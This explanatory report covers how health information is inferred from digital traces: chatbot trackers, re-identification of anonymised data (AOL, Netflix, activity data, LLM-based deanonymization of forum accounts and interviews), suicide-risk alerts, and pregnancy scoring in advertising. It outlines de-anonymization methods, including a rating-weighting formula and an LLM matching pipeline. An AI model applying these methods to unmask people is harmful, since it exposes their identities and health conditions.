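*Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?* (Zoltan, 2026) found ads in ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot in December 2026, but not in Claude, Perplexity or the Gemini app.

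A chatbot without ads can still pass conversations to advertising companies through trackers, pieces of code that report what visitors do on a website. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) tested the websites of 42 chatbots, including some that specialise in health. Twenty-one sent conversation titles to outside trackers, and nine sent users' exact words. *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* (Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) found that several of nine leading services passed on titles, prompts or screenshots, often with a lasting identifier for the user.

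The title of a chatbot conversation can reveal an illness. Chatbots commonly write these titles to summarise the conversation, so a tracker may receive "Managing bipolar disorder at work" and not need its own model to infer the condition. Bekos and colleagues found that many of the sites also sent trackers the user's email address.

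## Re-identification of anonymous records

A company that receives an email address along with the title of a chatbot conversation knows whose illness the title describes. The researchers who studied Bing searches and cursor movements instead worked with pseudonymous data, in which a code replaces each person's name but still links everything that person did. When Youngmann and colleagues flagged Bing users as likely to have Parkinson's disease, the flags harmed no identifiable person. An advertiser could perhaps have aimed ads at the coded browsers, but an employer or insurer would have needed names to use the flags. Re-identification links a pseudonymous record back to the person it describes, so a score on that record becomes a statement about that person's health.

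Health research often relies on a promise that anonymous records will not be re-identified. Horvitz and Mulligan describe large-scale public health studies of anonymised data, for example to detect side effects of drugs from search logs. Youngmann and colleagues relied on anonymity in place of consent. When researchers do ask for consent, they often assure people that the data will be de-identified, according to *Sharing digital health data responsibly* (Nebeker, Samiei and Kumar, 2026). Horvitz and Mulligan warned in 2015 that this is hard to guarantee because there is so much other data to compare the records with, a problem that two data releases in 2006 had already shown.

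### The AOL search logs

In the summer of 2006, a team at the internet company AOL published about 20 million search queries from 657,000 Americans, hoping to help academic researchers. Each user was identified only by a number. Within days, reporters at the New York Times had identified user No. 4417749. *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749* (Barbaro and Zeller, 2006) describes the queries that led to her. She had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, for homes sold in a particular subdivision, and for several people with the surname Arnold. The reporters found Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, who recognised the searches when one of the reporters read some of them to her.

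Arnold's search record also included "hand tremors", "dry mouth" and "bipolar". She explained that she often researched medical conditions for worried friends. A classifier like the one White and colleagues built for Parkinson's, which counted searches about shaking hands, might have scored her higher because of a friend's symptom. The reporters identified the right person, but anyone who read the queries as a list of her own illnesses would have been wrong about her health.

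AOL removed the data and apologised, but its spokesman said of Arnold, "There is not a whole lot we can do." Copies kept circulating, and several bloggers claimed to have identified other users.

### The Netflix ratings

In October 2006, Netflix, then a DVD rental company, released 100,480,507 film ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a $1 million contest to improve its recommendations. Each record held a code number, ratings and dates. Netflix said that even subscribers who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't reliably identify their records, because it had published only a sample and altered some of the data.

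Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed that this was wrong. They found little sign of alteration. Of two acquaintances whose records they located, one had at most 1 of 306 ratings changed and the other at most 5 of 229. They then wrote a program that compares a few known ratings with every record in the data and gives more weight to films that few people have rated:

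weight of a film = 1 / log(number of subscribers who rated it)

A film with 100 ratings counts 2.5 times as much as one with 100,000. The program accepts the best-scoring record only if its score is well above the second best. Otherwise it reports no match, which matters when the person may not be in the sample.

| What an outsider knows about a subscriber | Records singled out |
|---|---|
| Eight ratings, two of them possibly wrong, with dates accurate to 14 days | 99% |
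| Six of eight ratings, all for films outside the 500 most rated, with no dates | 84% |
| Two ratings, with dates accurate to 3 days | 68% |

Someone could learn this much by chatting with a colleague about films. However, the percentages come from simulations in which Narayanan and Shmatikov drew the "known" ratings from the records themselves. For a real test, they compared the data with public ratings on the film site IMDb, whose terms limited them to a few dozen users. They found strong matches for two users, with the best candidates 28 and 15 standard deviations above the runners-up, but could not confirm either match. They call this a proof of concept that does not show what share of IMDb users someone could identify.

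The match linked one of the two users' public IMDb account to a private viewing history that suggested his politics and religion. He also gave a low rating to *Super Size Me*, a documentary about fast food, and the researchers wondered whether this implied something about his size. As with Arnold, a correct match could lead to a poor guess about health.

In August 2009, Netflix announced a second contest, this time with demographic data about its customers. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission, the US agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices, contacted the company in October with concerns about re-identification. In December, four subscribers sued. According to MediaPost, one of them, using the name Jane Doe, alleged that she was a closeted lesbian and that exposing her rentals would harm her.

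Netflix cancelled the contest on March 12, 2010, in a statement reproduced in KDnuggets' *Next Neflix Prize cancelled due to privacy concerns* (2010). The FTC closed its investigation the same day. In the closing letter, Mithal (2010) records Netflix's promise to release any future data only to researchers who agreed by contract to limits on its use. The letter does not settle whether Netflix had broken the law. Horvitz and Mulligan describe a broader standard that the FTC later proposed. Companies would make data "not reasonably identifiable", commit publicly not to re-identify it, and hold anyone who received it to the same rules.

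In *An open letter to Netflix from the authors of the de-anonymization paper* (2010), Narayanan and Shmatikov called the cancellation a sad day for research. They had published their first draft two weeks after the original release. They had assumed that Netflix would learn from it and might limit a second release to customers who opted in.

### Why a few facts single someone out

Each fact known about the person behind an anonymous record rules out most of the people it could belong to. Suppose a dataset covers a million people and the facts in the table are independent.

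| Fact | Share of people it fits | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 1 in 2 | 500,000 |
| Aged 62 | 1 in 50 | 10,000 |
| Lives in a particular town | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| Keeps three dogs | 1 in 50 | 2 |
| Recently visited Italy | 1 in 20 | 0.1 |

None of these facts is secret or unusual. But the expected number of people in the whole dataset who would match all five by chance is only 0.1, so a matching record probably belongs to the woman. Real facts are correlated, so each one rules out fewer people than it would if they were independent. For example, if the town is a retirement community, her age excludes far fewer of its residents.

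*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) cites an often-repeated estimate that postal code, gender and date of birth together identify about 87% of Americans. The figure is high because 80 years of birth dates and two genders give about 58,000 combinations, so most people in a postal area with 10,000 residents share theirs with nobody else there.

Publishing only a sample gives less protection than Netflix suggested, because someone who matches a record in the sample may well be the only person in the population who does. *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* presents a method for calculating how likely this is. Of the matches the method rated more than 95% likely to be correct, fewer than 6.7% were wrong on average.

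To identify the person behind a unique record, someone also needs a second source that holds the same facts together with a name.

### Step counts and demographics

*Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets* (Na, Yang and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical employer that collects its workers' activity data through a wellness programme and later receives de-identified records from a healthcare organisation. If the employer could match the two, it would learn its workers' medical histories.

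To test this, the researchers used a US health survey in which 14,451 people wore a motion sensor on the hip for a week. They trained a model on each person's movement from Monday to Wednesday, totaled over 20-minute intervals, and on their age, sex, education, household income, race or ethnicity, and country of birth. The model then had to match the data from Thursday and Friday to the right record number. The table gives the results for the 4,720 adults in the 2003–2004 survey.

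| Information used | Adults matched correctly |
|---|---|
| Movement only | 5.9% |
| Movement, age and sex | 32.0% |
| All six demographic facts, no movement | 81.2% |
| All six facts and daily movement totals | 87.0% |
| All six facts and movement in 20-minute intervals | 94.9% |

For children in the same survey, the full model was right 87.4% of the time. The results from 2005–2006 were similar, at 93.8% for adults and 85.5% for children.

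The demographic facts account for most of the re-identification, although Na and colleagues present this as a finding about activity data. Movement data alone identifies about 6% of the 4,720 people, which is about 280 times better than random guessing. It is most useful for telling apart the few people who share all six demographic facts. Demographics would identify a smaller share of people in a larger group, since six facts that are unique among 4,720 people may fit hundreds in a whole country, though the researchers note that their sample is about the size of the workforce at a medium-sized business.

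Other features of the test also made the task easier. Both halves of the data came from the same week and the same sensor, and in the main analysis everyone in one half was also in the other. Accuracy was still 90.5% when a fifth of the people in each half had no counterpart, but the researchers expect it to fall substantially as the overlap shrinks. They matched record numbers and did not try to find anyone's name.

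Re-identification requires less demographic information when movement measurements are more detailed. Nebeker and colleagues cite a study called WristPrint, which re-identified people with 96% accuracy from one day of raw wrist-motion data. Raw data captures how someone walks, a detail that is lost in 20-minute totals. Since 2023, the US National Institutes of Health has required the researchers it funds to plan for sharing their data, and Nebeker and colleagues argue that this policy did not take into account that motion data can identify a person as a fingerprint does. They add that agreements not to re-identify participants usually include no process for enforcing them.

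Agreements to leave records anonymous also don't bind people who obtain the data without signing them, such as buyers on a commercial platform. UK Biobank lets approved researchers study health data from 500,000 volunteers. Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026) recount in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures* that de-identified data about its participants appeared for sale on commercial platforms overseas in April 2026. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported in November that UK Biobank would reopen access in stages, with stricter checks on researchers and closer monitoring.

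### Language models and pseudonymous accounts

Re-identifying people in the AOL and Netflix data took skill and labour. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) argues that the effort required was a practical barrier and that language models weaken it.

In February 2026, a team that included Lermen, in *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, reported the largest test so far on pseudonymous posts. It is hard to check a match to a truly anonymous person, so the researchers built substitutes for which they knew the answer:

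- They took 987 people whose accounts on the technology forum Hacker News linked to their profiles on LinkedIn, a professional network. They removed names and links from the forum accounts, then tried to find each person among about 89,000 forum users.
- They split the histories of 5,000 users of the discussion site Reddit into an earlier and a later part, a year apart, and looked for the later part among 10,000 candidates.
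- They tried to connect what 9,781 Reddit users wrote in a general film forum with what the same users wrote in smaller ones.

Language models condensed each account into a description, a search produced a shortlist of candidates, and a model compared them and chose one or none. The results use two measures, precision and recall. Precision is the share of proposed matches that are correct, like the positive predictive value of a health flag. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of people sought whom the system matches correctly.

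| Test | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Hacker News and LinkedIn | 54% | 45% |
| Reddit, earlier and later posts | 67% | 38% |
| Reddit film forums | 8.5% | 2.8% |

The best reported recall at 90% precision is 68%. Versions of the Netflix method adapted to the same data found 0.1% of people in the first test and 0.4% in the second. The film result is lower because the two halves of a user's activity had only 2.5 films in common on average. Recall was 3% for users whose two halves shared one film and 48% for those whose halves shared ten or more, so the risk grows with how much someone writes.

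More candidates make the task harder, but only slowly. In the Hacker News test, recall at 90% precision fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 63% with 10,000 and 55% with 89,000. The researchers fitted a line to these results:

recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(number of candidates)

Each tenfold increase in the number of candidates lowers the re-identification rate by about nine percentage points. Extending this trend gives 45% for a million candidates and 27% for 100 million, but nobody has tested pools of that size.

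The researchers say that an agent with internet access can do work that would take a human investigator hours. To limit costs, they used a cheaper model to choose from the shortlist and a stronger one to check a single candidate. A company or stalker therefore no longer has to pay for hours of work on each person.

The tests probably overstate how easily people can be re-identified. Users who link their forum account to LinkedIn may reveal more about themselves than users who want to stay hidden, even after the obvious identifiers are removed. Two halves of one account may also resemble each other more than two accounts that a person deliberately keeps separate. The researchers acknowledge both problems and can't rule out that the models memorised some of the posts in training.

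The main tests also included only people whose second account was among the candidates. In practice, many people would have no second account to find, and each of them is a chance for a false match. The researchers estimated that simpler versions of their system would still have a recall of at least 9% at 90% precision if only one person in 10,000 had an account to find. This estimate is hard to believe because it allows only about one false match per million people without an account, and the test included only 5,000 such people. Even if the system made no false matches among those 5,000, the true rate could still be hundreds per million.

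Identification rates are lower for people who really were anonymous. The AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, with identifying details removed. Lermen reports that the team's agent identified 9 of the 125 scientists interviewed, judging by manual checks. Wen and Li tried all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. Neither team could know how many correct matches it had failed to verify.

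Wen and Li also created 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people. The best models named the right person in 47–48% of them. These people had all introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to web pages about their work, so they were easier to find than most professionals. When Wen and Li kept only the answers that six of the models marked as highly confident, precision rose from 18–45% to 89–97%. This result is more worrying because it means someone who wants to expose a few people can discard most of the wrong guesses without checking them.

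Masking names did little to prevent re-identification. Wen and Li masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of interviews that models had already re-identified, and at least one model still identified 85% of them.

Users who send chatbot prompts through a service that hides their identity face a similar risk. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) tested whether a provider could recognise authors from their prompts alone. At a false acceptance rate of 10%, the provider could link at least one conversation to the right author for 50 to 75% of users in one dataset and about 10% in another. That false acceptance rate would produce many wrong links in any large group. In *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) matched anonymous peer reviews by the same author among tens of thousands of texts with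 accuracy well above chance.

### From a health flag to a named person

A named health flag can be wrong because the record was matched to the wrong person or because the health inference was wrong. As an example, a system might attach names to 1,000 flagged records with 90% accuracy, when only one flag in four is correct, as Youngmann and colleagues estimated for their Parkinson's screening. If the two kinds of error are independent, about 225 records would have both the right name and a correct flag, 675 would have only the right name, 25 would have only a correct flag, and 75 would have neither.

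| | Record of someone with the disease | Record of someone without it |
|---|---|---|
| Right name | 225 | 675 |
| Wrong name | 25 | 75 |

The system gets both the name and the diagnosis right for 225 of the 1,000 people (0.9 × 0.25 = 22.5%). One of the 100 wrongly named people might have Parkinson's by coincidence, but that would barely change the figure.

The errors may not be independent, since someone who writes a lot may be easier both to identify and to diagnose. However the errors overlap, the share is between 15% and 25%. Raising the precision of the matching to 99% would only lift it to just under 25%, because most of the additional correct matches would be to records with false diagnoses.

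If people have written about their own diagnosis under a pseudonym, anyone who identifies them can learn it without a model that predicts health conditions. If 90% of the matches between pseudonyms and real people are correct, about 90% of the matches will link a person to their true diagnosis.

The 225 people whose name and diagnosis are both correct lose control over who knows about their illness. Jane Doe's complaint against Netflix was about this kind of harm, since she feared exposure of something true. The 675 healthy people with the right name are in Arnold's position. An employer who sees the flag may believe it because the searches really are theirs. Arnold could at least explain her searches to a reporter, but still found the exposure distressing. UPI's *AOL snafu disrupts Georgia woman's life* (2006) described her life as "turned upside down".

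The 100 people wrongly matched to a record may find it hardest to defend themselves, because the evidence against them is someone else's behaviour. They can't explain searches they never made, and they may not know that the record exists.

A correct match can also cause harm long after it is made. Narayanan and Shmatikov point out that once a person's film history has been linked to their real name, they can't safely mention those films under a new pseudonym, because the old record would reveal who they are. The same would apply to a distinctive medical history.

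## Suicide-risk alerts on social networks

Posts on a social network usually come from an account that friends recognise, so anyone who infers that the writer is ill can act without first working out who the writer is. Two organisations used such inferences to try to prevent suicides. In 2014, the British charity Samaritans emailed people about worrying tweets from accounts they followed. In 2017, Facebook began scanning posts for signs of suicide risk and passing some of them to staff who could call the emergency services.

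### Samaritans Radar

Samaritans launched Samaritans Radar, a free plug-in for Twitter, on October 29, 2014. When someone signed up, the software searched the tweets of the accounts they followed for words and phrases that might indicate distress. If it found any, it emailed the subscriber a link to the tweet and asked whether they were worried. Those who said yes received advice on how to offer support.

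The charity wanted to give people a second chance to notice a friend's tweet. It cited a 2013 study that found an association between suicide rates and the rate of tweets from users judged to be at risk. But an association between these rates is weak evidence that any particular tweet comes from someone in danger.

Samaritans did not notify the people whose tweets it searched or ask for their consent. They could opt out by sending the charity a direct message, according to ITPro's *The Samaritans defend Twitter-monitoring app in face of privacy backlash*, but only if they had heard of Radar. TechRadar's *The Samaritans Radar debacle proved Twitter needs to better understand its users* recounts that the first objections came from people on Twitter who had experience of mental illness or worked in mental health. Anyone can follow a public account, so a bully could sign up and receive an email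 whenever a target seemed vulnerable. Critics also feared that people would censor their tweets and lose the support they had found on Twitter. Horvitz and Mulligan report that a petition against the app gathered 1,200 signatures.

In a statement reproduced by Responsible Data, Samaritans replied that subscribers saw only tweets they could already see. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, did not consider this sufficient. In its letter to the charity, published in *ICO: Samaritans Radar failed to comply with Data Protection Act* (2015), the regulator pointed out that an email from Samaritans "carries a lot of weight". A reader may take a tweet more seriously because a suicide-prevention charity has flagged it, even if the writer is not in distress.

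The regulator concluded that Samaritans was legally responsible for the data, that some of it probably concerned people's mental health, and that Radar was unlikely to comply with the law. It also questioned Radar's accuracy. Most people who tested the app before launch were connected to the project, and media reports suggested that only 4% of alerts were genuine.

Samaritans suspended Radar on November 7, after nine days, and apologised a week later. It closed the app permanently on March 10, 2015, and deleted the data. The regulator knew of no complaints that anyone had come to harm in those nine days.

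### Facebook's classifier

Facebook had long relied on users to report posts that suggested a risk of suicide, but many went unreported or were reported too late, according to Facebook's *Under the hood suicide prevention tools powered by AI* (2018). Facebook's engineers first tried a list of keywords, as Samaritans had, but it produced too many false alarms because people use the same words in other ways. *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* (Card, 2018) gives the example "I have so much homework I want to kill myself".

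The engineers then trained a classifier on posts that users had reported, using the decisions of Facebook's reviewers as labels. Their examples of harmless posts were reports that the reviewers had dismissed, many of which resembled the homework joke. These forced the classifier to learn finer distinctions than ordinary posts would have.

One part of the system scored the text of a post, giving more weight to phrases that were common in posts reviewers had judged suicidal. Another part scored the comments, because friends tended to write "Tell me where you are" under the most urgent posts and "I'm here for you" under others. A set of decision trees combined these scores with details such as the time of day and day of the week. Text accounted for about 80% of the weight in the best version.

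If the score was high enough, a trained reviewer read the post. Reviewers could show the writer helpline numbers and suggest contacting a friend. When they suspected imminent danger, a specialised team decided whether to ask the police or other emergency services for a "wellness check", a visit to see whether the person was safe. A Facebook spokeswoman told the law professor Mason Marks, for his article *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prediction* (2019), that the team's members had experience in fields such as law enforcement and crisis hotlines.

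Marks objects that Facebook trained the classifier on reviewers' decisions rather than actual suicides, so it may predict only what users and moderators think suicide risk looks like. Ernala and colleagues found that models of schizophrenia trained on similar substitutes performed badly on real patients. Facebook's reliance on comments may also be a problem, because posts by people with few friends give the classifier fewer comments to analyze.

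Facebook began using the system outside the United States in November 2017, "except in the EU at present" (Rosen, 2017, *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time*). Rosen gave no reason for the exception, but Chief Healthcare Executive's *Facebook and the intertwining of mental health machine learning and social media* attributes it to European privacy laws, which restrict the use of health data. The exception included Britain, where Radar had failed, because Britain was still in the EU.

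The system is still in use. Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, says in *Suicide prevention* that it uses machine learning to look for suicide risk in posts and live video on Facebook and Instagram "in many countries", which it does not list. Meta says the technology is not intended to diagnose any condition.

### Wellness checks

Meta has published counts of its contacts with emergency services, including in MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018) and its own *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026).

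| Published | Count | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Over 100 wellness checks in a month | Rosen |
| September 2018 | Over 1,000 wellness checks since 2017 | Card |
| November 2018 | 3,500 reports in a year | MPR News |
| July 2026 | Over 19,000 referrals in 2025 | Meta |

The first three counts cover only cases the AI detected. The last count covers both Facebook and Instagram and may include posts users reported, so it does not show how much the AI's share has grown.

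None of these figures measures the system's accuracy. Calculating its positive predictive value would require knowing how many of the people visited were really in danger. The spokeswoman told Marks, "Most of the time we do not know the outcome", because emergency services usually keep it confidential. Sensitivity would be even harder to measure, since it depends on how many people in danger the system missed.

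In 2017, Facebook said its AI was more accurate than reports from users, according to The Independent's *Facebook using artificial intelligence to help suicidal users*. Without data on outcomes, "more accurate" probably means that reviewers agreed with the AI's flags more often than with users' reports.

### Alerts from chatbots in 2026

Chatbot makers now run similar systems. OpenAI already alerted parents with accounts linked to their teenager's when it detected signs of serious self-harm risk. In May 2026, it added a feature for adults, described in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). A user can nominate a friend or relative, who must accept. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm in the user's conversations, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to do so in less than an hour. If they agree that the risk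 is serious, the contact receives a short message with the general reason but no details of the chat. Munmun De Choudhury, who led the study of postpartum depression on Facebook, sits on OpenAI's advisory council and has endorsed the feature.

In July 2026, Meta began alerting parents who supervise a teenager's Instagram account if the teenager's chats with Meta AI suggest a risk of suicide or self-harm. Staff review these chats first, but Meta says they will alert the parent even when the teenager's intent is unclear, although some of these alerts will be unnecessary. Meta is also building a way to contact emergency services about adults' and teenagers' conversations with Meta AI.

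Instagram already alerted supervising parents to repeated searches about suicide. Digital Watch's *Meta expands AI-powered teen safety protections across its platforms* reports that these alerts now operate in the EU. SAVE, a suicide-prevention organisation, reports that an August 2026 settlement with US states requires Meta to send them. In February, RTTNews' *Meta introduces alerts for parents on teen Instagram activity* reported that other charities had warned such alerts could leave parents "panicked and ill-prepared".

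Not every chatbot maker has announced such alerts. Anthropic restricts Claude to adults and disables accounts that appear to belong to minors, according to *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (Najib and Dunn, 2026).

The number of conversations makes review difficult. OpenAI's figure, reported in ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, works out at about 6,000 people an hour. Most of them probably have no linked parent or contact, but to cover everyone, OpenAI would need software to dismiss nearly all of these conversations before a small team of reviewers saw them. The existing alerts can also fail, according to a report covered in Chakarian's *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (2026).

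### Who receives the inference

| System | Who can learn that software flagged someone | Human review before an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Samaritans Radar | Any follower who signed up | No |
| Facebook's classifier | Reviewers, and emergency services in serious cases | Yes |
| Meta AI parent alerts | Reviewers and a supervising parent | Yes |
| ChatGPT Trusted Contact | Reviewers and a person the user chose | Yes |

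Radar sent alerts, including false ones, directly to followers. The person who wrote the tweet did not receive the alert, so they could not correct a mistake or know who had seen the alert. On Facebook, a reviewer can dismiss a false alarm, such as a joke about homework, before anyone the writer knows hears about it. If the reviewer is concerned, Facebook usually offers the writer help, which they can ignore.

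Facebook's design exposes fewer people to gossip and bullying than Radar's did, but it can do more harm when its reviewers are wrong, because Facebook can also send the police. A false alert from Radar might have led a follower to send an awkward message, while a false alarm that gets past Facebook's reviewers can lead to a police visit.

Trusted Contact gives users the most control, since they choose who will hear about a crisis and can change their mind. But it depends on them choosing someone before a crisis. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. Someone determined to hide such thoughts from everyone they know may not nominate a contact.

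### Benefits and harms

Rottenberg's death shows why people want these systems. Suicide kills about 47,000 Americans a year, and Marks accepts that the usual questionnaires predict attempts little better than chance. Many people don't tell a doctor about suicidal thoughts because they fear stigma or being hospitalized against their will. A system that scans what they write elsewhere could reach some of them.

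Most people with suicidal thoughts do not attempt suicide. Marks cites estimates that 9.8 million American adults seriously considered suicide in 2015 and 1.4 million attempted it. Even a classifier that identified exactly those 9.8 million would therefore flag at least six people who made no attempt that year for every one who did.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what follows an alert. People with suicidal thoughts may welcome an offer of help even if they would never act on those thoughts. Gregory Simon, a researcher who predicts suicide attempts from medical records, compares false alarms to those of a car's blind-spot warning, which do the driver little harm. Marks thinks the comparison holds for a referral to counselling but not for a police visit or forced treatment. Being held in hospital can be traumatic, and the risk of suicide is higher shortly after people enter or leave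 hospital.

Marks also describes the death of John Albers, a high school student. In January 2018, police went to his home after a caller said he had threatened suicide on a video chat, and an officer shot him as he backed a minivan out of the garage. The case shows that a wellness check can lead to the death of the person it is meant to protect, but it is not evidence against the accuracy of algorithms, because the warning came from a person. Meta's published counts do not show how often its referrals end in injury or forced treatment.

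James Toomey disagrees with Marks about regulation. In *On Social Suicide Prevention, Don't Let the Perfect be the Enemy of the Good*, he calls it "misguided and alarmist" to argue that Facebook's algorithm should face the same rules as medicine. His position is more persuasive for messages with helpline numbers, which a person can ignore, than for police visits, which can harm the person and are hard to avoid.

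Monitoring may also discourage people from speaking. Researchers told Scientific American that people sometimes block friends who report their posts, which makes those friends less likely to report again. Fewer reports would also weaken Facebook's classifier, which was trained on them. *AI-based Suicide Alerts and Self-harm Surveillance* notes that nobody knows how automated monitoring of people who call crisis services affects their willingness to seek help or the rate of forced treatment.

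### Marks on "emergent medical data"

Marks sees suicide prediction as one case of a wider practice. In *Emergent Medical Data* (2021), he uses the title phrase for health information that AI infers from data with "no readily observable connections" to health. He contrasts it with traditional medical data, such as X-rays and prescription records, which patients knowingly provide to people they trust. Doctors need a licence and use tests that researchers have checked over decades, but anyone with enough digital traces and the right software can produce emergent medical data, often without the person's knowledge. US health privacy law often does not cover this data.

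He proposes six ways to understand the practice:

- a way around health privacy laws
- a breach of the expectations under which people shared the data
- the practice of medicine without a licence
- the use of unregulated medical devices
- health research without the usual oversight
- a betrayal of users' trust

The rules for a suicide classifier may depend on how it is categorized. If it is a medical device, for instance, its maker might have to show that it is safe and effective before using it. Marks's suggestions include limits on collecting digital traces, regulation of the algorithms, restrictions on how companies use the results, and ethics review for research.

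Suicide detection fits his definition imperfectly, because much of Facebook's classifier is built to detect language about wanting to die, which has an obvious connection to health. The time of day a post is made is a better example of emergent medical data, as is the religious language that predicted diabetes in Merchant and colleagues' study.

Marks also claims there is little evidence that this kind of profiling works. To support this, he cites his own article on suicide prediction, in which he mainly objects that companies have not published tests of their systems. The lack of published tests is a reason to doubt the systems, but it does not show that they fail.

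Accuracy varied in later studies, from fairly good for gynaecological cancer (Barcroft and colleagues) to poor for depression (Müller and colleagues). Marks's claim is therefore too sweeping if it means that such models cannot predict illness at all.

His claim is stronger if "works" means that people end up better off. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research which found that chatbots were good at recognising distress but often failed to refer users to help. To find out whether alerts prevent suicides, researchers would need to compare outcomes for similar people with and without alerts, and Meta's referral counts don't provide that comparison.

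## Pregnancy scores and patient lists in advertising

Advertisers use health inferences to sell things, whereas suicide alerts are meant to help the person they concern. Advertisers can therefore profit even when most of their guesses are wrong, and they have a reason to hide those guesses from the customer. *How Companies Learn Your Secrets* (Duhigg, 2012), an article in the New York Times Magazine, describes the best-known example, a pregnancy score developed by the US retail chain Target.

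### Target's pregnancy score

Most people shop out of habit, but a new baby disrupts their routines, and a shop that sells them diapers may win their grocery spending too. Birth records are usually public in the United States, so offers from many companies arrive soon after a birth. Target's marketers wanted to reach women earlier, in the second trimester. They asked a company statistician, Andrew Pole, whether he could identify pregnant customers who did not want Target to know.

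Pole took his ground truth from Target's baby-shower registry, where women had given their due dates. Target recorded each shopper's purchases under a code number, so he could see what these women bought at each stage:

- In the first 20 weeks, they stocked up on calcium, magnesium and zinc supplements.
- Around the start of the second trimester, they bought more unscented lotion.
- Close to the birth, they bought scent-free soap, extra-large bags of cotton balls, hand sanitiser and washcloths.

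Pole used purchases of about 25 products, analyzed together, to give each shopper a pregnancy score and an estimated due date. He scored every regular female shopper in Target's national database and produced a list of tens of thousands who were probably pregnant.

Target first mailed advertisements to a small random sample of women on the list, and some reacted badly. The company then hid the baby ads among ads for things it thought pregnant women would never buy, placing a lawn mower beside diapers and wineglasses beside infant clothes. An executive told Duhigg, "As long as we don't spook her, it works."

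Duhigg gives no measure of the score's accuracy. The 87% figure in his article is for a shopper whom a Target employee invented as an example. The score may have worked less well for women who were hiding a pregnancy, since Pole developed it using data from women who had announced theirs.

A retailer does not need much accuracy, because a wasted coupon costs very little. Siegel (2020), in *When Algorithms Infer Pregnancy or Other Sensitive Information About People*, explains this using lift, which is how many times more common pregnancy is in the selected group than among all customers:

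share of selected women who are pregnant = base rate × lift

In his invented example, 2% of female customers aged 18 to 40 are pregnant. A model with a lift of 3 selects a group in which only 6% are pregnant, which could still be worth a mailing. But the same model might have a lift of 46 among the 0.1% of women with the highest scores, and 92% of them would be pregnant. Among a million of these customers, the top 0.1% would be 1,000 women, 920 of them pregnant. The retailer would be nearly certain about these women, even though it had found fewer than 5% of the 20,000 pregnant customers.

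### The story of the father

Duhigg also describes a man who walked into a Target near Minneapolis, angry that the company had sent his daughter, a high school student, coupons for baby clothes and cribs. When the manager phoned a few days later to apologise again, the father admitted that she was pregnant. The story comes from an unnamed employee who took part in the conversation.

The pregnancy-score programme is better documented than the story. Pole described the programme at a 2010 conference that Siegel ran, and later in interviews with Duhigg. Target told Duhigg that almost all of his statements contained inaccuracies, but declined to identify any.

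Siegel doubts that the model had anything to do with the daughter's coupons. He points out that Duhigg offers no evidence of a link, and that Target's disguised mailings should not have caught a father's attention (Piatetsky, 2014, *Did Target Really Predict a Teen's Pregnancy?*). In 2020, Siegel added that the story may be apocryphal, and that if it did happen, it was most likely a coincidence.

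The argument about disguise is weaker than it looks, because Target began disguising the coupons only after its tests had upset some women. Duhigg does not date the tests or the change, so the daughter could have received an early, undisguised mailing. It is unknown whether Target used the model to select her.

Piatetsky also quotes the statistician Kaiser Fung, who argues that Target mixed its coupons because many of the women receiving them were not pregnant. Both explanations could be true, since a lawn mower coupon hides Target's guess whether it is right or wrong.

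### From a page visit to a segment

Target used its own customers' purchases. Most health inferences in advertising pass through several companies, many of which the person has never heard of. Suppose someone reads an article about insulin:

- The reader's browser contacts outside companies to load ads and trackers. It gives them the page's address, along with an identifier such as a number stored in a cookie.
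- One of those companies adds the visit to the profile it keeps under that identifier.
- A rule or a model places the profile in a segment, a list of people who seem to share a trait, such as "likely diabetic".
- Advertisers pay to reach the segment, or a data broker sells the list.

For *Privacy Implications of Health Information Seeking on the Web*, Libert (2015) collected the top 50 search results for each of 1,986 diseases in April 2014 and loaded the resulting 80,124 pages automatically. Of these pages, 91% sent requests to third parties and 78% contained elements owned by Google. Referrer strings identify the page a visitor is reading to a third party, and 70% of them included the name of a condition or treatment.

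Some of these elements were visible, such as Facebook's "Like" button, which sent Facebook data about the visit even if the reader didn't click it. Others were single-pixel images. Even the page about HIV on the website of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, contacted Facebook, Twitter, Pinterest and Google.

Libert measured what browsers sent but did not examine what companies did with it. Most browsers have also changed since 2014 and now send third parties only the site's name by default, although a tracker's own code can still read the full address.

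More recent tests cover far fewer sites. Bekos and colleagues looked only at chatbots, and California officials tested one large health website, Healthline, in the fall of 2023. Healthline still placed 118 advertising cookies after the tester opted out in three ways, according to PPC Land's *Healthline settles largest CCPA violation case for $1.55 million*.

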